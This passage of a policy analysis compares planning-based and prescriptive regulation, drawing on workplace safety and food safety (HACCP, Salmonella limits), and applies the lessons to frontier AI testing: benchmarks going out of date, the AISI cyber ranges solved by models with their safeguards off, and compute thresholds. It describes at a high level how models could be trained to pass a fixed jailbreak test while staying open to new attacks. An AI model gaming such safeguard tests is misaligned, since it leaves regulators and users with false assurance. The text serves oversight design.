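The RAND study cannot fully separate the effect of the programme rule from the effect of an inspector's visit. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) isolated the effect of inspections in a study published in *Science*. Cal/OSHA had randomly chosen some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection, which created something close to an experiment. The researchers compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen.

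The inspected workplaces had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than the comparison group, and their injury costs were 26 per cent lower. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or made firms more likely to close.

This is stronger evidence than RAND's, because random selection makes it unlikely that the inspected firms were already safer or about to improve. But both groups were subject to the same California rules, including the programme rule, so the study shows that enforcement helps but not which kind of rule is worth enforcing. Inspectors also looked for specific hazards on their visits, and the improvement may have come mostly from that.

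A voluntary scheme in Pennsylvania, which certified employers that set up workplace safety committees, also suggests that what firms do matters more than whether they sign up. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2008) found that injury rates fell no faster at participating firms than at other firms. Among participants, however, rates fell faster at firms that complied well than at those that complied poorly. The researchers thought the committees probably did prevent injuries, but that too few firms had run them properly. Firms with good managers may also have both run better committees and had fewer accidents for other reasons.

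### Plants that had to plan for pollution

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of a planning requirement comes from pollution regulation. In the 1990s, 14 US states began requiring industrial plants to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time in states with and without this requirement. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases more than the others. They were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for example by changing a process so that it produced less waste.

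Coglianese and Nash cite an earlier version of the research, which found that plants with a planning duty cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) more than comparable plants did. It is hard to judge how large that difference is without knowing the plants' starting levels.

The comparison between states matters because a single state's record can be misleading. Massachusetts credited its planning law with at least part of a 41 per cent fall in toxic chemical use between 1990 and 1999, and an 87 per cent fall in emissions. But as Coglianese and Lazer point out, many other New England states also did better than the national average without a comparable programme.

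Bennear's design reduces this problem but does not remove it. State legislatures chose whether to adopt a planning law, and the states that did may have differed in other ways, such as how strongly the public cared about pollution. The outcome data also come from plants' own reports to a federal register of toxic releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

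Later work found a similar effect over a longer period. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* estimates that pollution-prevention programmes cut releases by 11 to 15 per cent across nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years. Its abstract describes these federal and state programmes as voluntary, so the study does not directly test the effect of a legal duty to plan.

Other environmental schemes had mixed results. Coglianese and Nash describe a voluntary federal programme for metal finishers that launched in 1998. Its roughly 300 members reported improvements since 1992, but many of these happened before the programme began. In another study, companies whose customers had required them to adopt an environmental management system reported better results on energy use, recycling and spills than companies with no system, but not on other measures. Coglianese and Nash concluded that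 management-based strategies deserve more use but are not reliable enough to be the main form of environmental protection.

Bennear's result does not apply directly to safety, because she measured toxic releases rather than injuries. A plant that releases less will often waste less material too. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, acting on the plan is frequently profitable, so requiring a plan can be enough. Preventing a disaster is different, because a firm may spend heavily on a safeguard that it never needs.

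### Frequent injuries and rare disasters

Even a perfect study of injuries would not show whether a rule prevents catastrophes. Most workplace injuries come from everyday events such as falls, cuts and strains, while a major explosion usually requires several safeguards to fail together. A firm can therefore reduce its injury rate with better boots and handrails even if its tank alarms have stopped working.

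Something like this happened at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. The refinery was subject to the process safety management rule. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had mistakenly taken falling injury rates as a sign that its US refineries were managing major accident risks acceptably.

Disasters are too rare to show how safe a single plant is, and even a whole industry may have too few to show whether a rule works. If 1,000 plants each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster every year, the regulator should expect one disaster in ten years. A new rule that halved the risk would cut the expected number to 0.5. But the chance of a decade with no disasters would be 37 per cent without the rule and 61 per cent with it, so a quiet decade would be only slight evidence that the rule had worked.

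The smaller accidents in Kleindorfer's data are common enough to analyse, and some may share causes with larger ones. For example, a leak that a second valve stops can reveal a fault that would cause a disaster if the second valve also failed. But small failures are useful evidence about large accidents only if firms report them honestly and the two have similar causes.

A firm can also more easily leave a hazard out of its plan when the hazard rarely causes accidents. Coglianese and Lazer observe that firms may have the most opportunity and incentive to conceal the hidden hazards they are best placed to find. An inspector can see that a floor is slippery, but may not know that an unusual mixture of chemicals could explode. If a firm leaves out the risk of explosion because the remedy is expensive, it might operate for decades before an accident reveals the omission.

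Regulators can still check the safeguards directly by testing the alarm, looking for overdue repairs and asking what the firm did after its last near miss. Food regulators can also take samples and measure contamination. For frontier AI, a low rate of harmful answers in ordinary use would be welcome, but it would be weak evidence that the model could not help a determined attacker make a biological weapon, just as a low rate of falls at a refinery is weak evidence that a major accident is unlikely.

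## What happened when food plants had to combine safety plans with measured limits?

A food regulator can test samples of a product for the hazard itself, which is rarely possible with the risk of an explosion. Since the late 1990s, the United States has required meat and poultry plants to write and follow their own safety plans, and has set limits on how often Salmonella may turn up in their products. Contamination fell in most products afterward. But many plans were poor, a court soon removed the main penalty for exceeding the limits, and lower contamination in poultry has not led to less illness.

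### Why sight and smell were not enough

For most of the twentieth century, government inspectors in US meat plants judged carcasses by sight and smell, a method called "poke and sniff". Coglianese and Lazer explain that it could not reliably detect microbes, since a carcass carrying Salmonella can look and smell normal. Faster production lines also put more demands on the inspectors' time.

Testing the finished product in a laboratory, the obvious alternative, takes time, and a plant sometimes has to ship perishable food before the results arrive. Bacteria are also spread unevenly, even within one batch, so a clean sample does not show that the rest of the batch is safe.

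Regulators in many countries therefore adopted hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), a management-based system for controlling contamination during production. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) issued its HACCP rule for meat and poultry in 1996 and phased it in from January 1998 to January 2000, starting with the largest plants. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most other food, wrote similar rules for fish and juice.

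### How HACCP works in a juice plant

Suppose a plant makes apple juice. Its staff draw a flow chart from the delivery of the apples to the sealed bottle and list the hazards at each step. The apples might carry traces of pesticide or E. coli from animal droppings, and a broken bottle could leave glass in the juice.

The plant then looks for critical control points, the steps where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. Washing the apples removes some bacteria but not enough, so the plant chooses pasteurisation as the control point for E. coli. Heat doesn't remove glass, so glass needs its own control point, such as a scanner on the bottling line.

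Each control point needs a critical limit. For pasteurisation, the plant decides that the juice must stay at 72°C or above for 15 seconds. A sensor records the temperature continuously, and a worker checks the chart every hour.

One morning the chart shows ten minutes at 69°C. Following steps already set out in the plan, workers hold back the juice made in those ten minutes and either reheat it or throw it away. They also find the cause, a worn valve, and replace it before restarting the line.

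The plant must also verify that the system works, for example by checking the sensor against a second thermometer and testing some of the finished juice. It keeps records of all this, so an inspector who arrives a month later can reconstruct what happened.

A plant could follow such a plan perfectly and still sell dangerous juice if 15 seconds at 72°C were too little to kill the bacteria. The FDA's juice rule is management-based, but it therefore includes a performance-based requirement for the treatment. The treatment must reduce the number of the most resistant germ likely to occur in the juice by a factor of at least 100,000, so that a million bacteria would become ten or fewer.

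### What reviewers found in the plans

US meat and poultry plants could use their safety plans without prior approval. In 2000 and 2001, the USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) reviewed the plans of 47 plants in depth. It found significant violations at 44 of them, according to *Meat and Poultry* (2002), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office. Of those 44 plants, 42 had an incomplete hazard analysis and 35 had a plan that did not adequately identify the critical control points.

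Some of the mistakes were basic. One plant based its hazard analysis on its staff's experience and had no documents to support it. Another tested a product for dangerous bacteria, but its plan did not list bacteria as a likely hazard and so included no measures to control them. A slaughterhouse recognised that animals might bring in a biological hazard, but named government inspections as its control. An AI developer's analysis of who might misuse its model could easily have similar gaps.

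FSIS had chosen the 47 plants because it suspected serious problems, so they do not show how common bad plans were. Its reviews of randomly sampled plants are more informative. In three districts, about 91 per cent of the sampled plants had basic deficiencies that inspectors had not recorded. Many of these deficiencies were failures to document the hazard analysis, which do not necessarily mean the food was unsafe.

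Inspectors contributed to the problem by failing to record some violations. In the 2001 fiscal year, they recorded no HACCP violations at 55 per cent of the roughly 5,000 plants, which surprised FSIS officials when GAO showed them the figures. The in-depth reviews had found serious problems with how 43 plants carried out their plans, yet inspectors had recorded no violations at ten of these plants in the previous 12 months.

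FSIS's ordinary inspectors could not judge the science in the plans, so the agency was hiring specialists who could. It had only 32 of them in May 2002, and one official thought it might need 500. The USDA accepted GAO's recommendations but felt the report gave it too little credit for its progress.

The FDA had even less contact with fish processors. Coglianese and Lazer report that it inspected each processor only once a year and looked at a single product line. About half the time that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the fish rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply.

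*Do Checklists Make a Difference?* (2018), by Daniel Ho and colleagues, tested whether more detailed instructions change what inspectors cite, using restaurant inspections in the Seattle area as a natural experiment. In 2005 the health department put some requirements on a checklist and left inspectors to recall the others unaided. The paper compared how often inspectors cited each kind of violation before and after the change, and found no detectable effect from the checklist. Reclassifying a violation as critical, however, had a marked effect.

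Checking a restaurant kitchen is simpler than judging a hazard analysis, and the study concerned instructions to inspectors rather than rules for firms. The study is still a reason to doubt that a longer list of items would have fixed the inspections GAO criticised. Telling inspectors which failures matter most might have helped more.

### Did food become safer?

Coglianese and Lazer report that Salmonella became about 10 to 60 per cent less common in meat and poultry after the HACCP rule, depending on the product. Illness from seven bacteria that the government tracks fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001.

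Neither figure has a comparison group, so other changes in farming, cooking or medical reporting could explain part of the improvement. The illness figure also starts before any meat plant had to comply. The same rule introduced both the safety plans and the Salmonella limits, so the figures don't separate their effects.

The evidence on the juice rule is better. In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP Rule*, Minor and Parrett (2017) applied difference-in-differences to data on illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008. This method compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in an unaffected group, so that trends common to both cancel out. They estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favourably with its costs.

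The estimated reduction is surprisingly large. It is roughly four times the average number of illnesses in reported juice outbreaks from 1995 to 2005, which was about 124 a year, or 1,366 in total (Vojdani et al., 2008). The two studies may have counted different things, since Minor and Parrett included all "juice-bearing products". They also measured the reduction against what would have happened without the rule, which could have been worse than the past. But outbreaks are few and vary widely in size, so a few large ones can change an estimate substantially. The largest in Vojdani's data caused 398 illnesses, more than a quarter of the total. It is more plausible that the rule reduced illness than that it reduced it by this much.

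The result also does not show that planning works by itself, because the juice rule combined a plan with a required reduction in germs.

### A limit without a penalty

FSIS set a separate Salmonella limit for each type of meat and poultry product, based on how common the bacteria were nationally. Inspectors took one sample a day until they had a full set. A chicken plant passed if no more than 12 of 51 samples tested positive, while the limit for ground beef was 7.5 per cent. A plant could therefore pass with some Salmonella in its meat, as long as it was not much worse than the industry as a whole.

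A plant that failed three sets of samples in a row was supposed to lose its government inspectors, and it could not operate without them. Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground meat, was the first serious test of this penalty. In its first set, 47 per cent of samples tested positive. In its second, 20.8 per cent did, although the company said its own tests of parallel samples had found 7.5 per cent. In 1999, when it was about to fail a third set, it sued the USDA on the day FSIS planned to withdraw its inspectors.

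Supreme Beef argued that the bacteria had arrived in the beef trimmings it bought, and a federal appeals court ruled in its favour in December 2001. The law let the USDA act against meat that insanitary conditions might have "rendered" harmful. In *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture*, Judge Higginbotham (2001) reasoned that "rendered" meant the meat had to become worse inside the plant, so the USDA could not use this provision to regulate the condition of meat when it arrived.

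The USDA replied that a sanitary plant should match its controls to the meat it buys, and that Salmonella in the final product indicated whether those controls were adequate. But FSIS tested the meat only at the end of the process, so it could not tell whether a plant had contaminated the meat or bought it contaminated. A company that adapts another developer's AI model might make the same defence, arguing that the model already had the dangerous ability when the company received it.

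The ruling took away the USDA's power to close plants for exceeding the limit, according to CIDRAP News' *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001). FSIS went on testing, but a failure now mainly brought more scrutiny. After a second failed set, a plant had to reassess its HACCP plan, and FSIS would review the plan in depth. GAO found that plants that failed two sets in a row took an average of 20 months from the first failure to pass a third set.

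### Naming the plants

The limit for chicken was lenient and achieved little. Ollinger and Bovay report in *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information* that the share of chicken samples with Salmonella rose from less than 10 per cent in 2000 to 14 per cent in 2005. Over the same period, the share fell by half or more in ground beef and in pig and cattle carcasses. The court ruling concerned beef, so it cannot fully explain the rise in chicken.

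Ollinger and Bovay blame the design of the limit. It allowed twelve positives in 51 samples, or about 24 per cent, so a typical chicken plant could get considerably worse and still pass. FSIS would also lower the limit only if contamination was falling across the industry, so a company that preferred a lenient limit had no reason to do better than required unless a customer insisted.

In 2006 FSIS replaced its pass-or-fail rating with three categories. Plants in Category 1 had no more than half the permitted number of positive tests, those in Category 2 had more than half but stayed within the limit, and those in Category 3 exceeded it. FSIS warned that it would favour publishing results if fewer than 90 per cent of chicken plants reached Category 1. In 2008 it began naming the chicken plants in Categories 2 and 3.

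Ollinger and Bovay followed 185 chicken plants from 2000 to 2010, allowing for differences such as plant size and age:

| What FSIS did | Change in the share of positive samples |
|---|---|
| 2003–04: proposed publishing results and increased scrutiny of poor performers | Down about 5 percentage points at plants that had exceeded the limit the year before, relative to the best plants |
| 2006: introduced the categories and threatened to name plants | Down 6 to 10 points |
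| 2008: named plants | Down another 3 to 5 points, but no improvement at plants with the poorest early records |

The threat of publicity seems to have done more to get plants to improve than the publicity itself. But FSIS made other changes in 2006, any of which could have encouraged plants to improve. It promised less oversight for Category 1 plants and more for the rest, and it began sharing genetic information about Salmonella with public health agencies, which made it easier to trace an outbreak to a particular plant.

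There was also no proper control group, because FSIS inspected nearly every chicken plant. Pork and ground beef plants, which did not face the same threat of publication, showed no comparable improvement. Ollinger and Bovay treat this comparison as only suggestive, since contamination in those industries was already following a different trend.

In 2011 FSIS cut the chicken limit from 12 positives in 51 samples to five. The USDA Economic Research Service found that the share of positive samples fell from about 14 per cent in 2006 to 2 per cent in 2014, and that three-quarters of this decline coincided with the disclosure policy and the stricter limit. This evidence again rests on timing, but the fall is large and reversed several years of deterioration.

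### Salmonella policy in 2025 and 2026

Contamination has fallen, but FSIS said in 2024 that it had seen no reduction in illness. The agency estimates that Salmonella from chicken still makes about 125,000 people ill each year, and Salmonella from turkey almost 43,000, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *USDA Withdraws Proposed Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products*. One possible reason is that the limits are based on how many samples contain any Salmonella, while the danger to a customer also depends on the number of bacteria and the strain.

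In August 2024 FSIS proposed limits based on both the amount of Salmonella and the strain. Its *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* would have treated certain raw poultry products as adulterated if they contained both at least ten Salmonella bacteria (strictly, colony-forming units) per gram or millilitre and any detectable amount of a high-risk strain. Companies cannot legally sell adulterated food, so the new limits would have had much more force than the existing ones.

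FSIS withdrew the proposal in April 2025 after receiving more than 7,000 comments. CIDRAP News' *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry* lists objections to the proposal's legal authority, scientific basis and likely cost.

In December 2025 FSIS also indefinitely postponed testing of raw breaded and stuffed chicken, for which it had adopted a limit of one bacterium per gram the year before. It said the available tests were inaccurate and produced false positives, especially at low levels of contamination. Michael Hansen, a scientist at the advocacy group Consumer Reports, replied that FSIS itself had identified a validated test (Henderson, 2026, *Support for USDA-FSIS’ Withdrawn Regulatory Framework for Salmonella in Poultry*). The dispute continued in June 2026, when Consumer Reports asked the USDA to release information about testing methods it had once approved but now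 considered unsatisfactory (Beach, 2026, *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing*). A limit this strict depends on a test that both sides trust, as would a pass mark for red-teaming.

Hansen also argued that plants add Salmonella to their products. In 2022 FSIS found it in about 4 per cent of chicken carcasses, 8 per cent of chicken parts and 24 per cent of ground and similar chicken. If processing spreads the bacteria this way, Supreme Beef's defence is weaker when the poultry companies use it.

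FSIS has kept the older limits and still publishes each plant's category. It updated them on 5 June 2026, according to FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026). Later that month it announced a voluntary pilot that gives more weight to plants' own controls. According to The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026), a plant can either measure Salmonella levels at several stages of production, which FSIS calls biomapping, or add a critical control point for Salmonella that it has shown to work. It can also ask to test carcasses less often.

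Biomapping could provide the measurements that were missing in the Supreme Beef case. If staff find little Salmonella on arriving birds and much more after cutting, they know that the problem arises in their plant and roughly where to look.

FSIS also plans to evaluate a shorter period for judging plants against the limits. NCC Washington Report's *FSIS launches Salmonella biomapping pilot for poultry processing establishments* (2026), from the chicken industry, says the period would start at 13 weeks instead of the current 52. Suppose 2 per cent of a plant's samples are positive for 39 weeks, then 20 per cent for 13 weeks. Its average for the year is 6.5 per cent, which is within a limit of five in 51, but its average for the last 13 weeks is about twice that limit. The shorter period would reveal the problem much sooner, but the result would rest on fewer samples and be more affected by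 chance.

### What the limits added to the plans

The limits were most useful in helping FSIS find the plans that needed a closer look. Of the 47 plants in the in-depth reviews, 31 were reviewed because they had failed two Salmonella sets in a row, and another 12 because tests had found Listeria or a dangerous strain of E. coli. At 15 of the 47, the hazard analysis did not identify the germ that had prompted the review as a likely hazard. One plant had failed two Salmonella sets without listing Salmonella, which the FSIS reviewers called "egregious".

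An inspector without scientific training could have read that plan and noticed nothing wrong, but the test results made the omission obvious. After a failed test, a plant still has to analyse its own process to work out whether to change its supplier, its water temperature or its cleaning routine. The plan also covers hazards that Salmonella tests would never detect, such as glass and chemicals.

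An independent red-team exercise could similarly check a frontier developer's threat analysis. If outside testers obtained dangerous help from the model by a route not covered in the analysis, the regulator would know the analysis was incomplete, even without an agreed pass mark for the test.

No study has compared plants that had both a safety plan and a measured limit with plants that had only one, so the benefit of combining them has not been measured. The combination was not enough in the chicken industry, where contamination rose from 2000 to 2005 even though plants had both. Contamination fell only after FSIS set a stricter target and gave companies a reason to meet it.

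## How quickly does a prescribed test go out of date?

FSIS kept its first Salmonella limit for chicken until 2011, more than ten years after plants first had to meet it. The limit was lenient, but the test behind it still measured the same thing. A fixed test of a frontier model would probably go out of date much sooner. Some recent AI tests lost their value within 18 months, and one lost it on first use. Rules about access, record-keeping and which versions to test go out of date much more slowly.

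### Version 1 in practice

Suppose Version 1 of the example clause takes effect in January 2026. Twelve testers spend 600 hours attacking a model's safeguards against biological misuse, using the 40 methods in the annex. At first the annex fairly summarizes what attackers know, so a model that resists all 40 methods is probably harder to misuse than one that doesn't.

But the developer can also read the annex, and it trains its next model to resist those 40 methods, which is much easier than making a model resist attacks in general. Meanwhile, attackers find new methods, and the developer adds tools that the annex does not cover. By the end of the year, the testers might be spending 600 hours confirming that old attacks still fail, and the log would show better results than before.

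An outdated safeguard test is dangerous because unsafe models pass it. An outdated capability test usually errs on the side of caution. Once every new model can complete the tasks, a law that bases extra protection on the result will require it for all of them. This may burden some developers unnecessarily, and the regulator can no longer use the test to tell which models need even more protection, but dangerous models are not classed as harmless.

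There is little public evidence on how long a list of jailbreaks stays useful. The closest available guide is how long capability tests stay useful, which is better documented.

### How long tests have lasted

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for AI models to fix. Experts had reviewed 1,699 problems, with three reviewers per problem, to remove the faulty ones. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to complete such tasks unaided was a key part of one risk level in the company's safety framework. A legislature writing a prescriptive law that summer could reasonably have named the benchmark as a required test.

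OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified eighteen months after releasing it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. The audit found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Some had tests that accepted a solution only if it used a function name that the problem never mentioned, and others had tests for features that the problem did not ask for. A model that failed all the faulty problems and solved everything else would have scored about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

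OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which suggests that the models had been trained on them. An annex of attack methods would have the same problem if the regulator published it, even if no developer deliberately trained on it.

MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge, lasted longer. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on it. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model scored 43.9 per cent when the test appeared in 2020, and a leading model scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting the scores.

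The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has gone through several generations of cyber tests. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports.

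| Test | Starting point | What happened | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Published in 2020 | Companies stopped reporting scores after 2025 results of about 90% | About 5 years |
| SWE-bench Verified | Published in August 2024 | OpenAI stopped reporting scores in February 2026 | 18 months |
| AISI's expert-level exercises | No model succeeded before April 2025 | A model succeeded 73% of the time in April 2026 | 12 months |
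| AISI's hardest simulated network | First used in late 2026 | Two models solved it in every completed run | None |

These cases are not a random sample. A benchmark that fails dramatically attracts more attention than one that stays useful, and cyber capability has advanced especially fast. A test can also become difficult again if someone replaces its questions, so its design may stay useful for longer than they do. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 100 per cent on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

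### AISI's simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. AISI's first range for corporate attacks, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

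The Last Ones was useful before any model finished it, because AISI counted the steps each model completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and the next best model 16. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones, also to measure partial progress. When a test gives partial credit, a regulator can see that models are getting close to passing it, which a pass-or-fail result would not show.

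The following month, Mythos Preview solved the range in six of ten attempts. It also became the first model to complete AISI's other range, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models.

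AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

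The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe the products that customers use. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further limits:

- Automated protection software was running, but there was no security team and no human or AI response to the attack.
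- AISI had turned off some Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, because they worked badly in the simulation.
- The systems had no security updates from September 2026 or later.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and the models had one narrow goal.
- An error in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip the first stage of the attack.

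On the other hand, AISI thought that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

These conditions limit what the result shows about attacks on real companies, but the range has still lost value for comparing models, because two models now have perfect scores. On the range, they differ only in speed and cost. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

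AISI could correct the router and add defenders. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, concludes that realistic tests probably now need active defenders. Such tests cost far more to build, and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are. If a law prescribed one, the results would therefore lose some of the comparability that makes a fixed test attractive.

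### How long rules take to change

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and its successor took effect 15 months later. Illinois's first compulsory audits will begin about 18 months after the governor signed the law. China replaced its February 2024 technical document with a national standard 21 months later, but kept the main test figures. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the duties in Article 55 took effect in August 2025.

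Governments can sometimes move faster. New York amended the RAISE Act about three months after Hochul first signed it, although she and the legislature had already agreed on the changes. A regulator with the power to revise an annex could also act sooner than a legislature.

Models can change a great deal while a rule is being revised. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. If amending a rule took two years, models could by then complete tasks 8 times as long at the slower rate and 34 times as long at the faster one. Two later models exceeded both trends, but AISI could not tell whether this marked a new, faster trend. Other abilities may improve at different rates.

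On these timescales, a legislature that had passed a law naming SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 might have been finishing its first amendment to the law when OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. A law naming Zero Energy would already have been out of date by the time a legislature drafted it.

### Tests that take months

Some of the most informative tests are also slow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

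In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. On cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. AI users tended to get further through each task even when they did not finish. When the researchers later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

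The trial measured whether people could turn a model's answers into working laboratory procedures, which a benchmark cannot measure. But only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could not rule out a considerable benefit from AI.

The trial also tested models that are no longer current. The laboratory sessions ran from June to August 2025, and the paper is dated February 2026. By December 2026 the models were well over a year old. A regulator could not safely use the result to reassure the public about newer models, or assume that those models would have produced a different result.

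A law that required this trial before every release would mean either delaying the release or running the trial on an earlier model. According to Constantin, AISI spent four days in mid-November 2026 testing GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI launched the model shortly afterwards. An eight-week trial would have had to start in September, or earlier still to allow time to recruit participants and analyse the data.

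A more practical use of slow trials is to check faster tests. A regulator could commission a trial every year or two on whatever models were then available, and compare the results with those models' benchmark scores. If models with high scores repeatedly gave novices little practical benefit, the regulator would know to put less weight on the benchmark. A prescriptive rule could set the date of the next trial without specifying which model to use.

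### The 10^26 threshold

The thresholds that determine which models a law covers can also go out of date. California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26 training operations. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers) or other material modification. A developer therefore cannot get below the threshold by leaving out the later stages. It is less clear whether the developer must count the computing used to generate training data with another model.

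In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that an Anthropic employee clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. These models therefore seem to fall below California's threshold even when the developer counts every stage the law names.

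This does not exempt Anthropic from the law. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer, and Kaplan said "most", so some of Anthropic's models may have been above it. But California requires the report before release only for frontier models, so a company could release a leading model below the threshold without a report. A new company that had trained only models below the threshold would have no duties under the Act, however capable its products were.

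The EU's default threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, and the Commission can also designate models below it. Article 55 will therefore apply to some models that the state laws don't cover.

Any fixed threshold will have this problem if training keeps getting more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. In the third year it would fall below the EU threshold too.

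Toner and Fist anticipated this in 2023, when they summarised workshops that two Washington think tanks had held on frontier regulation. They liked computing thresholds because a developer's use of computing is fairly easy to define and measure, and because a high threshold automatically exempts small companies. But they thought new methods might use less computing, and they expected strict duties to encourage creative accounting by developers trying to stay below the threshold. Americans had already split large payments into smaller ones to avoid a rule on reporting transactions above $10,000.

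A developer can also measure its computing more easily than anyone else can. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Anthropic's models had typically been too high. A regulator that relied on outside estimates could therefore have thought the threshold was working when it was not.

The alternatives have their own weaknesses. Toner and Fist's workshops considered benchmark scores, development costs and numbers of users. A benchmark would bring back the problem of tests that quickly go out of date, and a model with few users can still be dangerous. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Such a limit would reflect better pretraining algorithms. However, Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning,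 the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so it could miss improvements from that stage.

### What prescription does well

A fixed test allows comparisons between models that developers' own tests rarely allow. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* used AISI's first two ranges to compare seven models released over 18 months. If each developer had chosen its own range, nobody could have known whether a higher score came from a better model or an easier network. An old test can remain useful for comparing models for some time after it stops being a good guide to the limits of the newest ones.

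Prescriptive rules are also easier to enforce. An inspector with no knowledge of biology could check how many hours the testers worked, whether they had doctorates, and whether the log was complete. Inspectors at Cal/OSHA and FSIS found it much harder to judge a company's own plan.

Under SB 53, a developer can weaken its own framework by publishing a new version, but to weaken the test in Version 1 it would have to persuade the government to change the rule. If companies successfully lobby for a weak annex from the start, however, every developer can use it, just as every chicken plant benefited from a lenient limit.

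These advantages are the strongest argument for a prescribed minimum. A developer would run the official test, then any further tests its own analysis showed were needed. As the official test aged, the minimum would become less demanding, but it would still catch a developer that had done almost nothing.

Prescribing the content of that minimum remains difficult. In 2023, Toner and Fist thought it would be premature to write particular assessments into law because experts had not agreed on a set of them. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reached a similar view about one important field, writing in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting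 harder to measure".

### Details that should last

Some procedural details depend much less on what models can do. A rule can keep these for years if it describes them in general terms and leaves out numbers and names that will soon change:

| Part of the test | Wording likely to last | Wording likely to age |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | The version intended for release, and the same model with its safeguards off | A named product |
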